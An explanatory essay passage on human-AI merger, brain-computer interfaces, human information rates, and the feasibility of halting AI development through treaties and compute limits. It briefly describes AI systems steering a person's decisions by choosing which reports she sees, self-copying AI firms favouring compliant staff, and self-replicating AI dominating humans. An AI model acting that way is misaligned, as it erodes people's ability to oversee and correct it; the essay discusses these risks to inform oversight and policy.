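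In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) specifies more exactly what is missing. He calls a transition autogenic when one partner originates inside the other's lineage, as AI does in ours, and distinguishes three routes by which humans and AI might become one individual.

In one route, a powerful AI system lasts a long time and influences who thrives and who has children, but does not reproduce. Rainey thinks today's large models broadly fit this description, since their makers retrain and update them, so they improve without leaving offspring. Such a system could change human evolution a great deal, much as a new climate would, but it does not meet the conditions, because no union of humans and AI produces more unions like itself. This route most resembles the global brain of Turchin and Heylighen.

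In another scenario, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people, as the two ancient microbes did with each other. This could meet the conditions, but the partners might have conflicting interests, and something would have to restrain them. Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of major transitions, warned that self-copying AI could "replace or at least dominate humans", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. He and his colleagues want people to keep complete control over AI's reproduction, which would rule out this scenario.

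In the remaining route, parents pass AI on to their children while raising them, as in the 2023 proposal. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. He does not predict that it will happen, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

Rainey's more worrying example is a company. Companies vary and compete, but they do not usually reproduce. That could change if an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, because the owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit staff around it. The new company would closely resemble the old one, and competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects these companies to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

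Restaurant chains already do something similar with manuals and franchises, but the parent firm usually keeps control of its outlets, so opening one is more like growth than reproduction. An AI that could set up independent companies would be closer to true reproduction. It would also avoid the slow pace of human generations, since a company can copy itself within months.

### The fate of the mitochondria

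In every known transition, the parts have lost some of their autonomy, and Rainey stresses that they do not lose it equally. The archaeon's side of the ancient partnership gave rise to the nucleus, which directs the cell. Mitochondria are essential but subordinate. In humans, they have kept only 37 genes and depend on more than a thousand kinds of protein encoded by genes in the nucleus.

Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position. Although we made AI, selection on the combined unit would not depend on which partner made the other. Whichever partner was better placed to manage information and reproduction would come to direct the whole.

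According to the Max Planck Institute's account, Hochberg describes such a change as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the whole organism, but it is no comfort to people, who, presumably unlike bacteria, care about running their own lives.

The comparison with mitochondria understates the position of humans in the union Rainey and Hochberg imagine, where people supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Mitochondria supply energy but do not control the cell's reproduction, so people would be in a stronger position as long as new unions depended on human parents. They would lose that advantage in Rainey's example of the company, where the AI is copied and the staff are replaceable.

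Even a complete transition would not necessarily create a shared mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that many biological collectives evolve as individuals without thinking as one. He distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI, starting with using a tool. At the strongest level, the person and the AI keep and revise the same record of events, use it for many purposes, and connect it to the person's goals. He considers help with organising and retrieving information common today, but the strongest level "not established".

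### A population of one

Even if every company and family on Earth became part of a planetary organism, natural selection could not have shaped it for its own good, because there would be only one. It would have no rivals that do worse and no offspring to inherit its strengths.

Richard Dawkins raised this objection in 1982 against the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that living things regulate the Earth's air and temperature and so keep the planet fit for life. Animals have good hearts because animals with bad ones left fewer young. Dawkins argued that the Earth could have become good at regulating itself in the same way only if there had been many living planets. The badly regulated ones would have died, and the successful ones would have seeded new planets with life.

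A lone entity can still change by chance in ways that help it last. But McShea expects this to produce complex adaptations very slowly, because a single entity can try only one thing at a time and may not survive a bad mistake.

This is a problem for the superorganism claim. Selection could in principle act on nations, because there are many of them, but their boundaries are too open for them to be good individuals. The planet has an excellent boundary, because almost no person or message crosses it, but it has no rivals, so selection can't act on it.

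This problem doesn't make a planetary organism impossible, but it removes a reason to trust one. Gregory Stock found it reassuring that Metaman feeds and shelters people much as a body does its cells. But bodies look after their useful cells because bodies that didn't left fewer descendants, and no planet has been through that selection. Selection does act on companies, armies and ideas within the planetary system, but it favours the ones that spread, even if they harm the whole, as in Scott Alexander's example of fish farms without filters.

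Defenders can reply that order does not always need selection at the level where it appears. Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered Gaia's critics in 1983 with a computer model called Daisyworld. The model planet has only black daisies, which absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, and white daisies, which reflect it and cool them. Both grow best at the same moderate temperature. While the sun is weak, black daisies do better because they warm themselves, and as they spread they warm the planet. As the sun grows stronger, white daisies do better and cool it. The planet's temperature stays near the level that suits the daisies while the sun brightens considerably, although there is no selection among planets and the daisies have no goal of regulating it.

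Jablonka's point about societies and Heylighen's example of paths in the grass are similar replies. They show that a planetary system could become orderly and even stable without competing against other planets.

But Daisyworld works because what helps a daisy also happens to steady the planet. If the daisies that did best in the heat were black instead of white, the same process would warm the planet until everything died. Self-organisation can therefore produce a well-regulated world or a ruined one, depending on the feedbacks. To show that the planetary organism will be good for its members, its supporters would have to examine those feedbacks one at a time instead of appealing to how bodies treat their cells.

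They have two better replies. The first is that many of our institutions, such as courts and hospitals, developed among rival societies that copied what worked, and a planetary society inherits them. The second is that people can design what selection has not provided. In the 1960s and 1970s, health workers eradicated smallpox by tracking down the last cases and vaccinating the people around them. The planet had no ancestors from which to inherit an immune system, but people rid it of an infection much as a body would. This is encouraging, but it depended on people deciding what they wanted and working together, so it supports keeping human judgement in charge.

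With colonies on other planets, there would eventually be more than one planetary superorganism. Stock imagined the colonies as Metaman's offspring, and Moravec wanted several Metamans for safety. Selection could then start to act on whole planetary societies, but it would favour those that founded the most colonies, which might not be the ones that treated their people best.

The table shows how four cases score on the conditions for a new individual. The company in the table uses AI much as companies do now. It already has rivals, and it would gain offspring and heredity if AI carried its whole way of working into new companies. The planet would still have no rivals, offspring or heredity.

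| | Complex cell | Ant colony | Firm using AI | Whole planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Has rivals that differ from it** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Produces offspring of its own kind** | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| **Offspring inherit its traits** | Yes | Yes | Weakly, where staff or software carry routines over | No, as it has no offspring |
| **Parts reproduce only through the whole** | Yes | Almost entirely | No | No |
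| **Whole suppresses conflict among its parts** | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, through contracts and dismissal | Weakly, through treaties and trade |
| **Parts specialise for life** | Yes | Yes, in many species | No | No |
| **Parts depend on the whole to survive** | Yes | Yes, in the long run | No, staff can leave | Largely, for most people |

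## Could people in a merger keep up with the machines and still decide anything?

Rainey's warning that humans could end up like mitochondria depends partly on speed. If a merged being has to wait for its human part, the machine part will handle most of the information and probably direct the whole. Musk proposed a faster connection, on the assumption that people are held back by how slowly they type and speak.

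### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. Its main example is a skilled typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, compared with the five or six that a choice among dozens of keys could carry. Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. At one bit a character, the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

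People process information slowly even when their fingers aren't the limit. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study a scrambled cube, then solve it from memory. A record holder took about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or 65 bits, which is a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits a second. The results that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is only a rough figure. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

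Estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. Speech carries about 39 bits a second when they count sounds but about 13 when they count words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). The rate for making choices may be lower still. Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimate that cognitive control, which selects what the mind attends to, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016).

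The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in a New York Times article (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the body's unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that he and a colleague think this control carries most of a person's information. This is a good objection if the aim is to drive a robot body. It matters less for keeping a say in a merger, because deciding what the merged being should do is a deliberate act. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

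Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, also points out that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans that is never expressed. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of such a stream is an illusion. In their view, any of about a thousand (2¹⁰) thoughts could come next, so we feel as if we could have them all at once, but we have them one at a time. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and say he could just use a telephone. The cube results make this plausible, though it remains a prediction.

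Nobody knows why people can follow only one train of thought. Meister told Scientific American that if people could follow 1,000 in parallel, the gap between the senses and behaviour would be much smaller. Perhaps engineers could one day remove the restriction, but the result would be a very different mind, with all the problems Schneider raised about survival. The brain's limit also wouldn't apply to uploads, since a faithful upload that ran a thousand times faster would manage 10,000 bits a second by the same measure. Wanting to keep up is therefore a better reason to upload than to get an implant.

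### Implants in late 2026

The best long-term record of an implant in use comes from a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves that control muscles. It had left him paralysed and made his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

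He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. He rated 53% of his sentences as right on the first try, corrected another 13%, and called 26% mostly right. When he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, the system got over 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute. Mouthing them silently was faster, at about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%.

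The man's 56 words a minute with the implant is about 4.7 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method, before allowing for errors. He also moved a cursor at 2.9 bits a second. People using an ordinary mouse scored about 5 to 6 bits a second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, though the tasks were different. The implant transformed this man's life, but anyone who can type well would be slower with it than with a keyboard.

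Faster reported speeds can overstate how much information a user conveys. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists an implant that produced 91 words a minute, but the user was choosing from 50 set phrases. Each choice conveys at most 5.6 bits. If the phrases averaged five words, the user chose about 18 a minute, which is at most about 1.7 bits a second. The same system reached 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words.

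The implant company Paradromics reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits a second, in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026). This was measured in a preclinical benchmark, not in human patients. The paper estimates that electrodes on the brain's surface reach about 10 bits a second and devices inside blood vessels about 1. The 200-bit result shows that the hardware need not be the bottleneck. But Jiang argues that a device can detect a word someone is merely considering, or a movement she is about to cancel. Such signals become communication only when she chooses to express them, and more electrodes may do little to speed up that choice.

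Brain-implant companies are nearing the trials they need before they can seek approval. In November 2026 Neuralink said that US regulators had allowed it to begin such a "pivotal" trial, which may include people with ALS, after work with more than 30 participants. The implant itself remains unapproved, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. In June, Synchron, whose device reaches the brain through a blood vessel, was preparing a pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Paradromics began human trials in 2026 and is still testing feasibility, an earlier stage. All three companies are trying to restore lost abilities, so even complete success would not show that an implant can make a healthy person faster. It is also uncertain how long the implants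 will work well, because tissue reactions and failing electrodes can weaken the signal over months or years, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026).

Ultrasound, the method Merge Labs has chosen, is further behind as a way of reading words. One established version tracks blood flow, which rises shortly after nerve cells become active, so even a very fast scanner detects the activity late. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports that researchers have decoded intended finger movements this way through artificial windows in the skull. A study of 13 people with intact skulls measured only how blood vessels respond when someone holds their breath. In June the company Aleph published *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), which includes a detailed image of the vessels in a living brain, taken through the skull. The image is impressive, but imaging blood vessels is still far from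 decoding conversation. Merge Labs is counting on its added molecules to give a clearer signal.

A merger would also have to send information into the brain, which is harder. Zheng and Meister note that after decades of work on implants that stimulate the retina, all the patients were still legally blind. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the player's own hands, muscles and practised corrections. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge could be uploaded.

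### Linking brains to one another

Experiments that connect brains directly are even further from Bernal's compound mind. In *BrainNet* (2019), Andrea Stocco, Rajesh Rao and colleagues had five groups of three people play a game like Tetris. Two players, the senders, could see where a falling block would land, but the third, the receiver, had to decide whether to rotate it without seeing this. Each sender answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. A magnetic pulse to the receiver's head then produced a flash in her vision for "rotate" and no flash for "don't rotate". The senders saw her choice and could send a second answer.

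The groups were right about 81% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the experimenters made one sender's messages unreliable, receivers learned to trust the other sender. But each sender sent only one bit at a time, which is far slower than speaking. The receivers also used their own judgement to decide what to do with each message.

In 2025 Chad Bouton's team at the Feinstein Institutes in New York reported a richer link. Keith Thomas, who is paralysed, used his brain implant to move another person's hand and felt some of what it touched. This kind of link might let two disabled people help each other, but it carries only movement and touch. It brings people no closer to sharing a plan or a belief than a conversation does.

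### When people improve on the AI

People might still be worth keeping as slower partners if they knew something the AI didn't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse.

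Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. The person overrules the AI in a fifth of cases but cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Together they are right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of cases, compared with 90% for the AI alone. A person who is less accurate overall can still improve on the AI, but only by recognising the cases where it is likely to fail. That becomes harder as the AI's mistakes become rarer and subtler.

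Vaccaro and her colleagues reviewed experiments published between 2020 and 2023, which used much weaker AI systems than today's. The pattern they found should worry advocates of merging more than the average result does, because AI is now the stronger partner in many more tasks.

People and AI can still do better together than either does alone. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and several language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. However, a formula combined the answers, so no doctor had to decide when to trust a machine. People can therefore contribute knowledge to a joint decision without being in charge of it.

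The evidence from ordinary work is encouraging but incomplete. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals working with AI produced work about as good as that of two-person teams without it. But the experiment did not test AI working alone, so it cannot show how much the people added.

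More recently, in October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. So people still matter to most of the work at one of the most automated workplaces in the world. But the figure counts changes, not hours, so a programmer who spends ten seconds correcting an AI's direction counts the same as one who spends a day on the problem.

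### The cost of waiting for a person

Hours matter because a task can go no faster than its slowest necessary part. Let h be the share of the original working time that people must still do at human speed, and suppose that machines do the rest k times faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k)

If people do 5% of a task and machines do the rest 100 times faster, the whole task goes about 17 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines could not make the task more than 20 times faster, because the human 5% would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

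| Share people must do | Speed-up with machines 100 times faster | Limit, however fast the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| None | 100 | No limit from people |

In the 5% case, the machines spend about 84% of the total time waiting for a person. A rival that removed its people would work nearly six times as fast. An implant that doubled the speed of the human part would raise the speed-up from 17 to 29, a much smaller gain than removing the person would bring. If Zheng and Meister are right, an implant would not double the speed of someone who can already type and talk.

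This puts numbers on the pressure behind Bostrom's outsourcers and gradual disempowerment. The pressure is strongest where speed decides who wins, as in share trading or missile defence. It is weaker where customers want a human nurse, or where one error would do more harm than months of delay. A company that removes a person's 5% may finish sooner, but it may then go bankrupt if that 5% was preventing a disaster. This risk gives companies a reason to keep people only as long as those people catch errors that another AI would miss.

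### Setting aims without doing the steps

A defender of merging can reply that people can decide what the work is for without doing 5% of it, just as the owner of a house doesn't lay the bricks. Ten bits a second is plenty for giving instructions, since in principle it would let a person pick one plan out of a thousand every second. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about paralysed patients. A robot that predicts its user's needs could act on "sip beer" without being told where the glass is or how to lift it.

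This is the best answer to the speed problem, but it depends on the person understanding what she is choosing. Xie and Alanwar give an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 114,000 words in an eight-hour day. If a thousand AI agents each wrote her a 500-word report every day, she could read less than a quarter of them. Something would have to choose which ones she saw, and an AI that chose them could steer her decisions without disobeying her. She would need honest summaries and an independent way to check them, perhaps with AI from a different company.

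She would also need enough time to stop a mistake. A sensible rule might let the machines run freely but make them wait for her before any irreversible step. If such steps were rare, the rule would slow the machines only a little, but a rival without it would still gain an advantage. The rule would therefore have to bind rivals too, so merging would still require the kind of agreement that opponents of a halt say is impossible.

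People often find out what they want by doing the work. An architect may discover while drawing that the client's brief was wrong, and a novelist may change the ending after writing the middle. Someone who only approves finished plans has fewer chances to notice that she asked for the wrong thing. An AI could point out such moments to her, but it would have to recognise them first.

### How AI use affects judgement and skill

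Setting aims also requires people to keep using their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users. They found a severe risk of leaving the person with false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of replacing the person's moral judgements with the AI's in about 1 in 2,100, and of leading the person to act out of line with their own values in about 1 in 6,000.

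These rates are low, but a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about 77,000 of the first kind. The researchers mostly measured potential harm, because they could seldom see what people did afterwards. Their most troubling result is that users rated these riskier conversations higher than others. A company that trained its AI to please users could therefore make the problem worse, and a merged person's satisfaction would be poor evidence that she was still in control.

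In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, so the harm to learning seems to depend on how people use AI.

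Experts may lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced an AI assistant, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may explain the drop. But if the effect is real, relying on a machine makes people worse at noticing when it is wrong, and they need that skill if a person and a machine together are to do better than the machine alone.

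Relying on the same few systems could also make people think alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests. When asked many times for a metaphor about time, 25 models from different companies mostly produced variations on two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. The evidence that people are becoming more alike is thinner, although Xie and Alanwar report that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in human speech within two years of its release. This shows influence on how people speak, but not that they think alike, since people can share a vocabulary and still disagree.

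In all of these studies, people used an AI that was separate from them, and none of the studies followed anyone for a lifetime. The claim that a merger would make the same effects worse is an extrapolation. A close connection might leave less time to question a suggestion, but it might also let the AI detect a doubt that the person had not put into words and raise it. No experiment has compared these possibilities, because nobody has yet joined a healthy brain to an AI that makes plans.

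The man with ALS is the closest example of a merged person with a long record, and he gained a great deal of control over his life. A language model helped produce every sentence he "spoke", but it was used to find the words he was trying to say. He could read each sentence, correct it with his eyes or a cursor, and turn on a privacy mode that stopped the recording. He had time for these checks because he was talking to other people who were willing to wait.

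## Can AI development be stopped or slowed?

People who say that nobody can stop AI development rarely say for how long. A government might hope to stop it forever, hold it back for a few decades, or only slow it by a few years. Even if we knew that nobody could stop it forever, we would know little about whether someone could delay it by five years.

Katja Grace thinks many people confuse slowing AI development with stopping it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she says people often assume that if a delay can't last forever, "then it's essentially zero time", and that a rule is worthless if it misses a single dangerous project. A ten-year delay is plainly different from no delay, though whether it would be worth the drawbacks is a separate question.

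### When people have held back before

Restraint has tended to last when few people stood to gain by breaking it, or when others would have noticed violations. The table compares advanced AI with five cases of restraint.

| | Who would gain by defecting | How visible defection is | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Some recombinant DNA experiments** | A laboratory that published first | High, because the reward comes from publishing | Seven months, until safety rules replaced it |
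| **Human cloning** | Very few people | High, once anyone announces a birth | Since 1997 |
| **Biological weapons** | A state preparing for war | Low, because the work resembles medical research | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| **US and Russian nuclear arsenals** | Either power | High for missiles and silos | 1994 to 2026, with a gap |
| **Mirror bacteria** | Nobody obvious | Unclear | Since 2024, with no real test yet |
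| **Advanced AI** | Companies, armies and states | High for large training runs, low for small ones | Weeks, at single companies |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could cause disease. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The following February, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed. This pause did not become a halt, though Robin Hanson expects a pause to become one. However, Berg was addressing a small profession with almost no industry behind it, and AI research has not been like that for years.

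Human cloning shows that a taboo can last for decades without a world treaty. But this taboo is easy to keep, because a clone would take twenty years to grow up and would give no country an advantage, whereas an AI model can earn money within weeks. A better example, from Grace, is the genetic alteration of humans. Hardly anyone pursues it even though it could make a country more competitive, and a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

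AI already exists and companies depend on it, so it is too late to treat it as scientists have treated mirror bacteria. These would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making such cells, called on their colleagues not to create them. At that time the first mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and no company depended on it.

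The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent for AI, because biological research, like AI research, looks much the same whether its purpose is harmless or dangerous. The treaty came into force in 1975 without any provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly expanded its own programme through an organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. When a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Soviet Union cheated even though, as the blogger natezsharpe writes in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, armies already had more effective weapons and could give up biological ones relatively easily.

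American and Soviet negotiators did better with nuclear missiles, which both sides valued far more, because each side could count the other's silos and send inspectors. The START treaty and its successor limited the two arsenals for most of the years from 1994 to 2026. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons also went better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. A large AI training run is more like a missile silo than an anthrax laboratory, because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. But AI developers have a profit motive that the owners of warheads lack, which weakens the comparison.

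Even successful treaties seldom last forever. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and reports that none of them names conditions under which the whole treaty ends. They mainly set out what happens when one member wants to leave. An agreement on AI would therefore need its own test for when development could resume. Without one, members would have to choose between keeping the agreement indefinitely and leaving it.

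### Technologies that people left alone

Defenders of inevitability cite inventions that several people made at once, but the researcher Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people could have developed and didn't. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that states considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Soviet officials gave up an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing.

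Maas argues that we underestimate how often people deliberately hold back a technology. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and tend to forget the ones that were never built. They also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This is a good point about memory, but a list of candidate cases is only a start. Many of them need more study, and in some the people in charge did conclude that the technology was useless or too expensive.

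Grace's examples are stronger because people held back for safety or ethical reasons despite large benefits. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her colleague Rick Korzekwa describes three more in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023). Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have prevented most research into it. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times more expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial came only after regulators had approved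 several vaccines.

These cases show that people don't pursue every technology that would benefit society. They are weaker evidence that people would give up a technology that benefits its owner. Korzekwa shares this doubt, because no single company could have collected most of the gains from a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine. AI companies, however, can charge for what they make. He also points out that doubling the number of nuclear plants roughly doubles the risk, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. A rule that stopped nine out of ten projects would therefore greatly reduce nuclear risk but might be useless for AI.

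Grace replies that nobody would gain from a machine likely to kill its maker, so leaving it unbuilt takes no special virtue. She is right if the builders believe the machine is that dangerous. On her argument, restraint therefore depends on how likely the people in charge think it is that the machine would kill them. This is much like the race between two powers, which one optimist could be enough to start.

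Restraint can also end suddenly. For decades, climate scientists avoided the subject of deliberately cooling the planet. After the prominent scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

### How governments could enforce a halt

The most capable AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make them. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize, builds a plan for a halt on this fact in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026):

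1. Governments ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing.
2. They move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that none go anywhere else.
4. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for a banned run.
5. Governments restrict research that would let people do more with less computing.
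6. Rival countries verify one another's compliance.

People could keep using existing AI as long as it wasn't dangerous. If two countries stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the use of the models running on those chips.

A halt to AI development could still be useful even though inspectors could not find every chip. *Plan A*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies on sales records and the visibility of giant data centres to trace chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The team estimates that a country secretly training an AI on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive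 advantage, though this estimate comes from a model of an untested situation.

When a halt begins matters more than whether its coverage is perfect. Peter Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The finished model is a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A government that waits until a dangerous model exists would have to watch almost every small cluster in the world. Barnett considers a system dangerous if it can substantially help people build a catastrophic one. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so on a strict reading of that definition, the best time for a halt may already have passed.

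### How fast the limit leaks

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computing weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. If L is the limit that keeps a given ability out of reach today, and the computing needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the limit has to be

L ÷ rᵗ

If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and r is 3, the limit has to drop to 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²³ operations, after five years.

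An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. The last column below shows when a cluster of 100 such chips, which might fit in a large room, could do the same job, also in 100 days.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit after five years | What a banned run would then take | Years until 100 chips are enough |
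|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 900 chips for 100 days | 8 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | 120 chips for 100 days | 5 |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | One chip for a month | 2.5 |
| 50-fold | 3 × 10¹⁷ | One chip for 13 minutes | 1.5 |

Nobody knows which row is right. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reaches a median of about tenfold, by comparing earlier models with later ones that matched them using less computing. Individual comparisons ranged from twofold to four-hundredfold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. An analysis for MIRI, *Catch-Up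 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, puts one estimate at sixtyfold. Companies seldom reveal how much computing they use, so all these figures depend on guesses.

The bottom row is a reason to distrust the highest rates as long-term forecasts, because it is hard to believe that five years of research could reduce a job for 29,000 chips to 15 minutes on a single chip. Tenfold is the best current guess for the recent rate, but a halt would change the conditions that produced it.

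Much of the measured progress may have depended on using more computing every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models far more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In its experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, people working below a computing limit would gain less from each discovery, and the limit would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests.

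Epoch AI is cautious about this result because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. It also thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress. Some of that data comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's answers. Distillation spreads abilities that some model already has, so during a halt it would help developers who are behind catch up with the best existing models more than it would help anyone overtake them.

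A limit that never falls would still slow AI down. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose that ability rises by equal steps whenever computing multiplied by efficiency grows by the same factor. Freezing the computing then leaves only the gains in efficiency:

pace under a fixed limit ÷ pace today = ln r ÷ ln 5r

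This comes to 41% if r is 3 and 59% if r is 10, so ten years of progress would take about 25 years if r is 3 and 17 if r is 10. A fixed limit therefore delays progress by years, but stopping it would require lowering the limit over time.

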